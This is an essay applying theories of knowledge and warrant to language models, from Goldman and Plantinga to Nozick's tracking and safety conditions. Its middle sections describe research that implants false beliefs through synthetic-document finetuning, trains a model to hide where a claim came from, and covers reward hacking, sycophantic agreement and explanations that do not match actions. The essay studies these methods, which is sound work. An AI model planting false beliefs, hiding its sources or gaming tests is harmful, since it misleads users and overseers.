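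Goldman had earlier considered the reverse case, in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking becomes reliable. He was unsure what to say about it, but one option was to count only how reliable a process is where nobody has arranged the surroundings to fit the beliefs it produces. People can also make a model's predictions come true. If a company's managers adopt whatever plan a model predicts they will adopt, its predictions will be accurate, but their accuracy will not be evidence that the model can find out what the managers intended.

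### Proper function

Alvin Plantinga thought that these cases had a common cause. His example is a brain lesion that makes its victim believe, among many absurd things, that he has a brain lesion. Whenever the lesion produces this belief, the belief is true, but the victim does not know that he has a lesion, because his belief results from a malfunction. Plantinga therefore holds that warrant requires proper function, a suitable environment and a design aimed at truth, as well as reliability. The demon's victims may have faculties that work properly but are in the wrong environment, which would explain why we do not blame the faculties.

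The Truetemp case is harder for Plantinga. The surgeon designed the device to produce true beliefs, and it works as intended. A defender must either deny that the device is part of Truetemp's own design or accept that Truetemp knows the temperature. The same question about what belongs to the design arises for any system that engineers build and later modify.

A trained model has designers, so it is literally designed, whereas some take talk of an animal's design to be a metaphor. But developers design the training, which produces computations, few of which anybody planned. Whether the part that produces "Canberra" is aimed at truth therefore depends on what the training rewarded. If it rewarded probable text, the answer may be true as a side effect of a design aimed at something else, which on Plantinga's view is not enough for warrant. Fine-tuning for truthfulness strengthens the case for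 warrant and fine-tuning for approval weakens it, even if neither changes the answer.

Peter Graham replaces the designer with functions of the kind Millikan describes, and asks whether a belief-forming process is reliable under the normal conditions for performing its function. Perception meets this standard because those conditions don't include demons. For a model, the obvious candidate for normal conditions is the range of prompts on which training shaped it. A question about capitals in plain English is well within that range. A prompt that an attacker builds from nonsense strings to confuse the model is outside it, so a resulting false belief would not count against the process. This may be a fair way to assess the model's faculties, but it does little to reassure users if attackers are common. Reliabilists who appeal to normal conditions also have yet to explain clearly what makes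 conditions normal.

### Competence

Sosa's virtue reliabilism evaluates the believer's abilities rather than belief-forming processes. A competence is a disposition to succeed when one tries, and an epistemic competence is a disposition to reach the truth. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is correct because the believer exercised such a competence.

Sosa uses this to answer cases like Gettier's. In an example of Lehrer's, a colleague named Nogot gives someone misleading evidence that he owns a Ford. She concludes that somebody in the office owns one, which is true only because another colleague, Havit, does. Sosa says that her competence in weighing evidence explains why she holds the belief but not why it is correct. Critics have asked what exactly it takes for a belief to be correct because of competence.

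Even so, the distinction is useful for models. When a model with a strong tendency to agree replies "Canberra" to a user who has just suggested it, the answer is correct because of the user's competence. When the model trained on the shuffled table gives the same answer, it may recall the table perfectly, but the answer is correct only because the fault happened to put that name in the right place. Process reliabilists can reach these verdicts too by choosing the right description of the process, and they argue that Sosa has to make the same choice. If a competence is a general disposition to be right about geography, it cannot explain why one geographical belief is knowledge and another is not. If it is a disposition to be right when using a particular method, it is hard to distinguish from a reliable process, and the generality problem returns.

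Sosa's account also raises the question of who deserves credit for a correct answer. When a model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, mapmakers have recorded the fact, writers have repeated it, developers have selected the text, and the model has stored the name and produced it. Most people also learned this fact from others, and we still say that they know it, so the contribution of others cannot by itself show that the model lacks knowledge. The model's own contribution is easier to see when its sources disagree. If it has read both "Sydney" and "Canberra" many times and settles on "Canberra" because it gives more weight to careful sources, its own competence explains much of its success, but if it does so only because that name occurred more often, the credit belongs mostly to the people who wrote the text.

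## How content and warrant come apart

The model that learned capitals from atlases and the one that learned them from the shuffled table both believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but only the first learned it from a good source. Other things reliably match the facts but have no beliefs. If we assume that models can have beliefs and that a reliable source is enough for warrant, we can distinguish four cases.

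| Case | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content with warrant | A model that learned from atlases that Canberra is the capital | It has the belief, and its source is mostly right |
| Content without warrant | A model that learned the same thing from the shuffled table | It has the belief, but its source is mostly wrong |
| Reliable indication without belief | A working thermometer, or a database of capitals copied from an atlas | Both depend on the facts, but neither reasons or acts on what it records |
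| Neither | Tea leaves that happen to predict tomorrow's rain | They don't depend on the weather, and they believe nothing |

Shanahan denies that a bare model believes anything, so he would move the model with the atlases to the third row, next to the database. People would still belong in the first two rows, because they also learn capitals from good and bad sources.

Reliable indication takes more than agreement with the facts. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) gives the example of a thermometer that reads 72°F when the room next door is also at 72°F. The reading carries information only about the thermometer's own room, because it would have been the same whatever the temperature next door. Accidental agreement is easy to find inside a large network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a proof by Gröger and colleagues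 that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and outside properties grows with the size of the model. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this effect in evidence that large models come to represent the world in similar ways, many of the reported similarities disappeared. An activation may therefore correlate with truth by chance, without reliably indicating it.

### Functions that are rarely fulfilled

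On teleosemantic theories, content without warrant need not be rare. These theories make a state's content depend on its function, and a thing can have a function that it hardly ever performs. A state could therefore be about capitals even if it were nearly always wrong about them.

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defines a thing's function by its history. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did. It need not be able to do F itself, so a defective can opener is still for opening cans. Most things of its kind may also fail to do F. In Millikan's best-known example, nearly all sperm fail to fertilise an egg, but fertilising an egg is still the function of each one.

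The argument from function to unreliable content then goes as follows:

1. What a state represents depends on its function.
2. A thing's function depends on what earlier things of its kind did that explains why it exists, and they may have done it only rarely.
3. A state can therefore have the function of occurring when p is true, even if states of its kind mostly occur when p is false.
4. Such a state represents that p and is usually wrong.

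Suppose that a rabbit loses 1 unit of energy when it runs away and 100 when it fails to run from a fox, and that foxes cause 5% of rustles in the grass. A rabbit that stays put loses an average of 5 units per rustle, while one that runs loses 1. Selection favours rabbits that run at every rustle, so it favours an internal state that represents a fox and is wrong 95% of the time.

The weak point of the argument is the function chosen in its first premise. Someone who agrees with Neander about the toad could say that the rabbit's state represents a rustle, in which case it is nearly always right. The argument depends on Millikan's view that the state represents whatever must be present for the running to serve its function. People who reject teleosemantics can reach a similar conclusion through Fodor's theory. On that theory, a zookeeper whose zebra thoughts are mostly caused by painted mules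 still has thoughts about zebras, provided that the mules cause them only because zebras do.

Millikan's definition also covers states that have no ancestors, such as a belief that a model formed once, from one table. On her account, a thing can derive its function from the device that produced it, even if the device worked in such poor conditions that the thing cannot perform that function. If training gave a model a mechanism for storing capitals, and the shuffled table led it to store "Lima" for New Zealand, that state has the derived function of matching New Zealand's capital but fails to perform it.

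Weights assembled by chance still have no content on this theory, because they have no suitable history. A history of occasional success is enough to give weights content, even if they are far from reliable.

### Dretske's single source for knowledge and content

Dretske tried to explain both knowledge and content in terms of information, which would connect the two much more closely. According to Jaeger (2004), Dretske holds that someone knows that a thing has a certain property if and only if the information that it does causes or sustains her belief that it does. Dretske's learning-period theory also derives a belief's content from information.

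Dretske gives three reasons why information, in his sense, requires a probability of exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that a thing is red and 0.91 probable that it is round would carry both pieces of information. Yet it might not carry the information that the thing is red and round, since the probability of both could be below 0.9. Second, information could be lost along a chain. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A only about 83% likely, even though each link meets the 0.9 threshold. Third, someone who knows only that a ball came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, although the probability is 0.94.

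In *Probability and information*, Suppes thinks that Dretske is wrong to require a probability of 1, but that his general plan can survive the mistake. The requirement is especially hard to meet for anything learned from text. Suppose that an atlas correctly records a capital 98% of the time, that an article correctly copies the atlas 98% of the time, and that a model correctly learns from the article 98% of the time. The whole chain is right about 94% of the time, which is no better than the bag. On a strict reading of Dretske's definition, the model therefore does not know the capital, and neither does anyone who learned it from a book. The model's structures may also lack content, since the definition requires them to have carried information while the model was learning.

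Dretske answers such worries with the idea of a relevant alternative. On his view, a signal can carry information even if error is conceivable, as long as nothing in the circumstances makes error a real possibility. A misprint in a carefully made atlas might then be irrelevant, but the fault in the shuffled table is clearly relevant.

Even if this works, a belief can have content without being knowledge once learning is over. Content requires a structure to have carried information during the learning period, while knowledge requires information to cause or sustain the belief. Dretske needs that gap to allow for false beliefs, so in his theory content and warrant have a common origin, but a belief can have the first without the second.

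### Whether beliefs must be mostly true

Donald Davidson argued for a more general connection between belief and truth. An interpreter who does not know a people's language can observe which sentences they accept and in what circumstances, but what they accept depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speakers believe. To interpret them, she has to assume that they are mostly right about what is in front of them, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. If they accept a certain sentence whenever it rains, she takes the sentence to mean that it is raining.

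Davidson thought charity was more than a useful method, because a belief is about a thing only against a background of true beliefs. We say some ancient people believed the earth was flat. But if they also thought that the earth was not something people walk on, had no seas and was small enough to hold, it would be unclear whether their belief was about the earth. Similarly, a model can be wrong about whether Canberra is Australia's capital. But if it also placed Canberra in Peru, called it a river and denied that anyone had ever lived there, we would have little reason to say it had false beliefs about the Australian city. Davidson concluded that most of a believer's beliefs must be true, and that any belief that fits well with the rest should be presumed true.

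One can accept this and still distinguish content from warrant. Much of the true background may be trivial, such as that cities contain buildings and are larger than houses. These beliefs help us understand what an error about Canberra means, but they don't make the error less likely. The method is also harder to apply to a model. Herrmann and Levinstein note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that models lack the evolutionary and cultural history that people share, so an interpreter cannot assume the common ground she relies on with other people.

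Their own accuracy criterion also links belief to truth, partly for a practical reason. They want a belief-like representation to be useful to researchers as well as to play the right role in the model, and one that was usually wrong about simple facts would be hard to recognise or use. This is a good reason to look for accurate representations first, but it does not rule out that an inaccurate one could be a belief.

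A model's overall accuracy is evidence about a single belief if we know nothing more specific. Suppose that a model has 100,000 beliefs, of which 97,000 are true, and that 1,000 of them concern the birthdays of little-known people, of which only 400 are true. Someone who picks a belief at random should be 97% confident that it is true. If she then learns that it is about one of these birthdays, her confidence should drop to 40%, because the model's accuracy on such birthdays is better evidence than its overall accuracy. Whether the belief is warranted depends on how the model came to hold it, which overall accuracy does not show.

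### A belief that goes out of date

Suppose a model's training text ends in June 2025, when Maria Lopes is mayor of a town, and someone else takes office the following January. The model still believes that Lopes is mayor. Its belief is now false because the content stayed the same when the mayor changed.

All the model's beliefs of this sort have become less reliable, including those about mayors who are still in office. If 20% of such posts get a new holder each year, the proportion of initially true beliefs still true after t years is 0.8ᵗ, or 80% after one year, 64% after two and 51% after three.

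The model may believe only that Lopes was mayor in June 2025, which remains true. Whether this is right depends on how the model uses the belief. If a user gives the date as 2028 and asks for a letter to the mayor, and the model addresses it to Lopes without comment, it is treating her as the present mayor. If it warns that its information may be old, the dated reading is more plausible. Models sometimes take account of when their training data ends. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that an unmodified model, when asked about events after that point, declined to answer about half the time and gave the cutoff as its reason. However, declining to discuss an unfamiliar event is easier than noticing that a familiar belief is out of date.

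Goldman's conditional truth-ratio suggests why the belief loses its justification even though the model acquired it well. In this example, only about half of true beliefs about a mayor are still true after three years. A model with the current date in its prompt could also infer this, and on Goldman's view, failing to make that inference would count against the belief.

### False facts implanted by training

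Researchers can also give a model a false belief deliberately. Slocum and colleagues mainly used synthetic document finetuning. For each false claim, they prepared a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, each about 500 tokens long. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One of the 24 false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F.

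They measured how deeply the model held each belief in three ways:

- For generality, they gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- For robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in text that assumed the claim, or had a second model argue against it over four turns.
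- For internal representation, they used probes to check whether the model's activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

Most of the implanted beliefs did well on all three measures. The model trained on the cake documents used 450°F in its work, and other fine-tuned models usually defended their beliefs in debate. When Slocum and colleagues gave a reasoning model up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically, its implanted beliefs hardly weakened. Putting a persuasive description of the false claim in the prompt also influenced related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Directly editing the weights worked poorly throughout.

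Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Schwitzgebel would call this kind of mixed pattern in-between belief.

The ordinary truth probes classified most claims as true whether they came from training or only from a prompt, so they missed a difference that was clear in debate. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 before testing it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the false implants, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier news. Even a successful probe may have detected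 something other than disbelief, since the synthetic documents contained an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

The most telling result about warrant comes from Slocum and colleagues, who rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and respected, invented, or missing. These changes made no noticeable difference to what the model believed. Consistency among the documents and direct statements of the claim mattered much more. In this setting, at least, the model did not give extra weight to sources that looked careful, though doing so is one way its true beliefs could have been warranted. The test changed only how credible the documents looked, so it does not rule out that models learn to trust some sources during pretraining.

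### Later experiments on implanted beliefs

Implanting one belief can make others less reliable. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained models on synthetic documents describing unusual behaviours, then asked them whether people, companies and substances were real or fictional. They compared the usual method, which trains a finished chat model, with one they call grafting, which trains the base model and adds the resulting weight changes to the chat model. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B.

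| Measure | Unmodified model | Usual method | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Probability that the Tyrell Corporation (from *Blade Runner*) is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Average gap between real and made-up things, in percentage points | 87 | 31 | 70 |

Training on documents about another subject damaged the model's judgement about Harry Potter. These figures are next-word probabilities and may overstate what the model would act on. Slocum and colleagues also put a special tag in front of each synthetic document, and Nutter and colleagues found that such a tag removes much of the damage. Even so, a tester who checked only the implanted belief would have missed a large change in the reliability of the model's other beliefs.

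Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, question whether the depth measures are sufficient. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave more widely, but telling them in the training prompt that the hacking is acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect by first training a model on about 56,000 documents with that message. The model then approved of reward hacking on every behavioural measure, even when challenged. After it learned to hack, however, it misbehaved more than hacking models that had not seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

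One would expect a model that fully believed hacking was acceptable to misbehave less, but this model misbehaved more. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and bad conduct. In a separate experiment, documents that created a new association between hacking and certain ethical views did steer later learning as intended. The belief here was about what is acceptable, so the result may not carry over to beliefs about cake temperatures. But it does show that a state can pass tests of answering, reasoning and resisting challenge and still affect later learning in ways we would not expect from its apparent content.

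In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to believe any claim that appeared inside a special tag in its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, the share of responses showing belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. When a user pushed back, the new beliefs were weaker than ones implanted by separate training.

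Naming a source is not usually a sign of disbelief. A person who says she read the name of a capital in an atlas still believes it, and she has told her listener what the belief rests on. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's comparisons, the original model acted on the tagged claim in 30% of its responses, but in only 8% did it do so without citing the prompt. Their measure excludes responses that cite the prompt because a model that cites the tag may merely be following instructions, but this also favours beliefs that have become detached from their source.

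Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not citing the tag, which raised the rate further. They warn that this makes the measure less trustworthy, because the model may have learned to hide its source without believing the claim any more firmly. They also checked a readout of the model's activations for words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words showed up much more for false claims in the tag than for true ones, but in the trained model they showed up no more for false claims. This is evidence against the model merely hiding its source, though a model could disregard whether a claim is true without believing it.

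### What training history contributes

The cake model could acquire a false belief about oven temperatures because it had already learned to represent cakes, ovens and temperatures from ordinary text. The synthetic documents only had to combine these existing contents in a new way. On a teleosemantic theory, the earlier training gave the representations their functions. On Davidson's view, it would also have supplied the true beliefs that make an error about cakes intelligible.

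Whether the new belief has warrant depends on the documents. They would have given 450°F whatever temperature bakers used, because the researchers had chosen the figure in advance. The accurate text that taught the model what an oven is does not support that number. One model received 20 true and 20 false claims. Even if every implant succeeded, believing whatever the synthetic documents asserted would give it true beliefs only half the time. A reliabilist who describes the process that way would deny warrant to the true beliefs as well, but one who counts the researchers' choice of true claims as part of the process might not.

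This division of labour fails when the documents introduce a new name. After the usual training, Nutter and colleagues' models gave a probability of about 95% that things invented in the synthetic documents were real. On a causal theory, an invented company's name refers to nothing, because there is no company for it to be causally connected to. Any content the model's belief about the company has must therefore come largely from the same documents that fail to warrant it.

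## Telling knowledge from a lucky true answer

Slocum and colleagues implanted some true claims in a model, but they could have used the same method to implant false ones instead. A true belief implanted this way would produce the same answers as a true belief the model learned from an atlas. Epistemologists separate knowledge from luck by asking what the believer would have thought if things had been slightly different. Testers can ask the same about a model, but they have to decide which differences matter.

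### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge tracks the truth. Write B_M(P) for "S believes P by method M", ¬ for "not", and □→ for "if this were so, that would be so". Besides a true belief, Nozick requires two things:

- sensitivity: ¬P □→ ¬B_M(P)
- adherence: P □→ B_M(P)

Philosophers evaluate such conditionals by imagining possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and ranking them by similarity to the actual world. Sensitivity requires that S not believe P in the closest worlds where P is false, and adherence requires that S believe P in the closest worlds where P is true. The one-line versions of both conditions come from Stern's *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021), which was withdrawn by Stern because a technical definition later in the paper was faulty.

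Ernest Sosa proposed a different condition, safety:

- safety: B_M(P) □→ P

In words, if S were to believe P by this method, P would be true. This is the contrapositive of sensitivity, but the two aren't equivalent, because conditionals of this kind don't entail their contrapositives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives an example from David Lewis, in which Olga went to a party and Boris stayed at home to avoid her. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but it doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too.

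A belief can therefore meet one condition and fail the other. In one of Goldman's examples, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to be right. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in another close world she reads the thermometer and believes something false, so her belief is not safe. Someone's belief that she isn't a brain in a vat being fed false experiences can be safe but not sensitive. It isn't sensitive because she would still believe it if she were one, and it is safe as long as she isn't one in any close world.

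Many epistemologists prefer safety because sensitivity has awkward consequences. A customer in a coffee shop would not believe she was there if she were at the office, so she can know where she is. Being in the shop implies that she is not at home dreaming of it, but she would believe she was not dreaming even if she were. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sensitivity theorist must therefore say that she knows she is in the shop but cannot know that she is not at home dreaming of it, even by deducing it. Jonathan Vogel adds that we surely know that not all 72 golfers in a tournament will hit a hole-in-one at the same difficult hole, although we would believe this even if they were all about to do so.

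### Why the method matters

Suppose a model reads on a town's official website that Maria Lopes is mayor. If she had left office, the site would have been down for updating, and the model would have relied on an old memory that she is mayor. If we ignored how the model formed its belief, we would have to call the belief insensitive, because the model would have held it even if it were false. That seems wrong, because the model actually read a site that is kept up to date. Nozick therefore asks what the model would have believed by the same method. If she had left office and the model had still been able to read the site, it would have found her successor's name there.

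Necessary truths show that even this isn't enough. An equation such as 42 × 17 = 714 is true in every possible world, so a belief in it can't be tested for sensitivity, and Nozick accepted that sensitivity could not be a condition on this kind of knowledge. Sosa's version of safety is automatically met by anyone who believes the equation. But suppose a person tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. If the coin picks the first, she is lucky to have a true belief, even though that belief could not have been false.

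Duncan Pritchard and Timothy Williamson solve this by looking at everything the method might have led her to believe:

- broad safety: for every close world w and every proposition Q, if S believes Q by method M in w, then Q is true in w

The coin could easily have led her to the false sum, so her method fails.

We need the same repair for the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, even though this isn't a logical truth. Canberra is the capital in all the worlds close to ours, so anyone who believes it, for whatever reason, is safe in Sosa's narrow sense. That includes the model trained on the shuffled table. The model's belief may even be sensitive. If Melbourne had been the capital, the original table would have had "Melbourne" in Australia's row, and if the fault had moved the rows exactly as it did, the model would have learned "Melbourne" instead. Only broad safety gives the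 verdict we want, because the fault could easily have put "Lima" in that row, and the model would then have believed that Lima was the capital.

Pritchard and Williamson differ on how much error safety allows. Williamson forbids false beliefs in every close world, while Pritchard forbids them in the closest worlds but tolerates a few in worlds slightly further away. Pritchard's reason is that luck comes in degrees. Someone who survives a sniper's shot that misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone who survives one that misses by a metre, because the world in which she dies is closer. Williamson also warns that which worlds count as close depends partly on whether we are already inclined to say that the person knows, so safety can't serve as a recipe for deciding cases. A tester who wants to use it that way has to fix the close cases in advance and defend the choice.

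Safety is probably not sufficient for knowledge either. Avram Hiller and Ram Neta adapt one of Gettier's examples, in which Smith has good but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. She knows nothing about Brown's musical ability, but he is so untalented that he does not win in any close world. So her belief could not easily have been false, but she is still right by luck.

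### Which nearby cases count for a model

The simplest nearby case is another run of the same prompt. At temperature zero this reveals almost nothing, because a bad method will repeat its lucky answer. At higher temperatures, some run could always produce "Sydney", because the network gives every token at least a tiny probability. If every possible error counted as a nearby case, however improbable, no model would know anything that it answered by sampling.

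The same argument would rule out most human knowledge of the future, since nearly any prediction has some chance of being wrong. Williamson responds that safety is not a matter of low probability. He may be right, but then the tester has no number to aim for. Safety is also a condition on beliefs, and a rare token may change the answer without changing any belief, much as a person may say the wrong name by a slip of the tongue.

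A tester can paraphrase the question to check whether the answer depends on the wording. If it does, the model may have no settled belief about the capital, so the tester should establish that the model has a belief before concluding that the belief is unsafe.

Misleading context is harder to interpret. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson describe someone who sees a student she knows well, Tom Grabit, steal a library book. Tom's mother has been saying that Tom was far away and that his identical twin was in the library, but the mother is delusional and there is no twin. If the witness had heard this, she would no longer have been justified in her belief, but she didn't hear it, and she knows that Tom took the book. Similarly, a model that gives up the answer "Canberra" after reading a forged government notice may have known the answer before reading it.

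If a model says "Canberra" because the user has just suggested it, its belief does not count as knowledge. The model is simply agreeing, and the user could easily have suggested "Sydney" instead. The tester therefore needs to know whether a suggestion influenced the original answer before she can interpret a failure under misleading suggestions.

These variations change the prompt or the run but not the training. If a source may have been good only by luck, we have to compare cases where the source itself was different, since close worlds don't have to share our past. Suppose Sally sees red shoes in a showroom lit with red lamps and believes they are red. If the owner could easily have put out white shoes that morning, she doesn't know their colour, because white shoes would have looked red too. Likewise, if the software could easily have produced a table with different errors, those possible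 tables count when judging whether the model knows the answer.

Retraining a large model on each possible table would be enormously expensive, so it is more practical to ask the model about other entries from the same source. A model that learned "Canberra" from the shuffled table will also have learned that Lima is the capital of New Zealand, and under broad safety, this false belief counts against the method.

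Testers also have to decide how to score "I don't know". Safety requires only that the beliefs a method produces be true. Someone who sees a car approaching can know that it is coming even if, in a close world, she turns to look at a squirrel and fails to notice the car. A model may therefore decline some questions without penalty under safety, while adherence counts each of those refusals as a failure.

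### An example with paraphrases

Suppose a tester asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" 100 times at a moderate temperature and gets "Canberra" every time. She then rewords the question in 100 ways and asks each version once. Sixty versions use the word "capital", and 40 use phrases such as "the seat of Australia's national government" instead.

| Wording | Canberra | Sydney | Declined | Errors among answers given |
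|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 100 runs | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Paraphrases with "capital" | 54 | 2 | 4 | 4% |
| Paraphrases without "capital" | 4 | 32 | 4 | 89% |
| All paraphrases | 58 | 34 | 8 | 37% |

The perfect score on the original wording is weaker evidence than it looks. Even for that prompt, 100 correct runs are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. The paraphrases also show that the model's success depends heavily on one word.

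If the method is "answering questions about Australia's seat of government", the model is wrong in 37% of the cases where it answers, and its original answer was unsafe on anyone's view. If the method is "answering questions that contain the phrase 'capital of Australia'", the error rate is 4%. Pritchard might then count the answer as safe if the two errors came from unusual wordings, but Williamson would not. This is the generality problem again, although here the results suggest how to describe the method. Accuracy drops sharply when the question doesn't contain "capital", as one would expect if the model associated a phrase with a name and otherwise chose the country's most famous city. That explanation would also cast doubt on whether the model believes anything about the seat of government.

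### Five definitions of knowledge, and a survey

Fierro and colleagues made the most direct attempt to apply philosophers' definitions of knowledge to language models. They adapted five definitions and asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. In the table, ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement, and ratings of 1 and 2 count as disagreement.

| Definition | A model knows p if and only if | Credited to | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
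|---|---|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge | p is true, and the model believes p, everything that follows from p, and nothing that implies p is false | Sartwell | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| j-knowledge | p is true, the model believes p, and its inference is at least partly interpretable | Nozick | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| g-knowledge | the model's "knowledge bank" includes p | Williamson | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
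| v-knowledge | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | Zagzebski | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| p-knowledge | the model probably has tb-knowledge of p and of p's relevant consequences | Austin | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The names abbreviate true belief, justification, *sui generis* (of its own kind), virtue and prediction. Linda Zagzebski's virtue theory aims to exclude luck. In one of her examples, someone fabricates evidence against an innocent man, and a conscientious judge finds him guilty. But someone else has secretly swapped the man for the real killer, so the killer goes to prison, though not because the judge acted well.

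The list omits process reliabilism, although it includes the related virtue definition. The paper also attributes the justified true belief definition to Nozick and says that Gettier challenged it. Nozick's own theory is the tracking theory, which he published 18 years after Gettier's article. The paper cites Williamson for the view that knowledge can't be analysed into simpler parts, but omits his safety condition. As a result, none of the five definitions depends on what the model would have believed in nearby cases, except so far as belief itself requires consistency.

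The survey had 105 respondents, of whom about 53 identified as philosophers and 38 as computer scientists. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. In both groups, more people said that models could have knowledge in theory than said that they have it now. Among the philosophers, 24% said that models could and 33% that they could not, compared with 55% and 21% of the computer scientists. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things.

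These results are a rough guide to opinion in 2024. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists, and they judged the definitions by reading statements about a scientist, not a model, who establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. For brevity, the statement for tb-knowledge left out the requirement to believe everything that follows, which may be why so many philosophers thought it too weak.

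### Testing whether a model knows that platypuses are mammals

Fierro and colleagues also propose a protocol for testing most of the definitions, and try several on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, which contradicts the first, so the model fails the test for tb-knowledge. It passes the test for p-knowledge, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs is right about nearly all mammals and leads to mostly correct predictions.

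The failure may only reflect how people talk. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "birds fly", and a zoologist might say it without denying that platypuses are mammals. A follow-up question about exceptions would have helped to show which meaning was intended. The definition is also too demanding for people, since nobody believes everything that follows from what they know. Someone can know the axioms of arithmetic without believing every theorem.

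Under the protocol for j-knowledge, the model must be confident in the true statement, and the tester must either trace the belief to training text that clearly states it or find reasoning that supports it. When asked to explain step by step, Llama-3 listed the features of mammals, matched them to platypuses and noted the exceptions. Since the steps were correct, Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model has j-knowledge.

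Correct written reasoning does not show that the model holds the belief because of that reasoning. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested how often a model's explanations match its successes. When the model chose ways to make programs run faster, about 72% of its changes worked, but only 41% of its explanations fitted the measurements. In one case it recommended processing several numbers at once, which sped up the program, but it wrongly attributed the speedup to reduced memory delays. When it adjusted the settings of a training run, 90% of its explanations were right but only 60% of its changes worked. The study covers two kinds of task, so these gaps may not be typical.

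Chacón Sartori describes the successes in the first task as luck. But the paper also suggests they came from sound rules of thumb in the training text. If so, the choices were not lucky, and only the explanations were wrong. A tester therefore can't tell from the quality of an explanation whether the answer was a guess or knowledge.

To test for v-knowledge, Fierro and colleagues would trace the answer to training data and then show that the model knows the data is reliable, perhaps with a probe that separates reliable from unreliable text. This is circular, because it uses knowledge to test for knowledge. A model might also represent which sources are reliable but ignore the difference when it forms beliefs, as the model that Slocum and colleagues trained seemed to do, so the tester would need evidence that reliability influenced what the model learned. Fierro and colleagues advise against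 g-knowledge because, if a model knows whatever it can state, "knows" adds nothing to "believes".

### Tracing an answer to training data

Both the j and v protocols depend on finding out which training documents produced an answer. One method uses influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if one document had counted for slightly more or less in training. Influence functions come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

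Let θ be the trained weights, L(z) the model's error on document z, and L(q) its error on the answer under test, which is low if the model gives that answer a high probability. The influence of z on q is

I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) show how the error on the document and the error on the answer change as each weight changes. The matrix H describes how sharply the average training error curves around θ, and so how much the rest of the data limits changes to the weights. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H estimates how far the document would move the weights. Taking the product of that estimate and ∇L(q) then gives the effect of the movement on the answer.

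Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradient is −0.5 for an atlas page and −0.4 for the answer "Canberra", and H is 2. The page's influence on the answer, I, is −(−0.4) × ½ × (−0.5) = −0.1. It is negative because giving the page more weight in training would lower the error on "Canberra", so the page supports the answer. Removing the page from a training set of n documents changes the error by about −I/n, so with 1,000 documents the error would rise by about 0.0001.

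The formula is hard to compute mainly because of H, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, like the one in the platypus example, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. Researchers therefore approximate it, but they still have to compute a gradient for every document they want to compare. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the error, which is at best roughly true of large models.

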